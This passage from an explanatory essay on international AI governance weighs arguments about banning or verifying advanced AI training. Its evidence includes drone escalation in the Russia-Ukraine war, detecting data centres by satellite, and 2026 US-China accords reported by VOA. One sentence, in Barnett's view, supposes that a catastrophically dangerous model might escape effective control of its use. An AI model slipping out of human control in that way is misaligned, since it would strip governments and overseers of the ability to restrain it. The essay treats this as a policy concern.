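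Dasdan's main recent example is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on controlling such weapons. The war is good evidence that countries at war quickly adopt useful technology, but weaker evidence about countries at peace that have agreed to inspections, because Russia and Ukraine had no such agreement to enforce.

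Some of Dasdan's other claims are also too broad. Verification is nearly impossible for copied weights and small groups of chips, but satellites can find most data centres large enough to train the best models. Very few newcomers could build an advanced chip factory, although they can easily run a public model. His argument is therefore strongest against a ban on every agent, which would have to cover copied models running on small groups of chips.

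Barnett takes a position between the two. He thinks governments can still restrain training but may lose that ability as chips spread and training methods improve. He also thinks that if a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, controlling its use might be prohibitively difficult. This is the most convincing view on the evidence so far. It implies that waiting could have serious consequences, although nobody knows when governments would lose the ability to restrain training.

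All of these proposals need cooperation between the United States and China, which is still limited. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners agreed to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China was not among them and criticised such exclusive groups. A planned system for the United States and China to warn each other about serious AI incidents was not yet working. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump said later that month that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.
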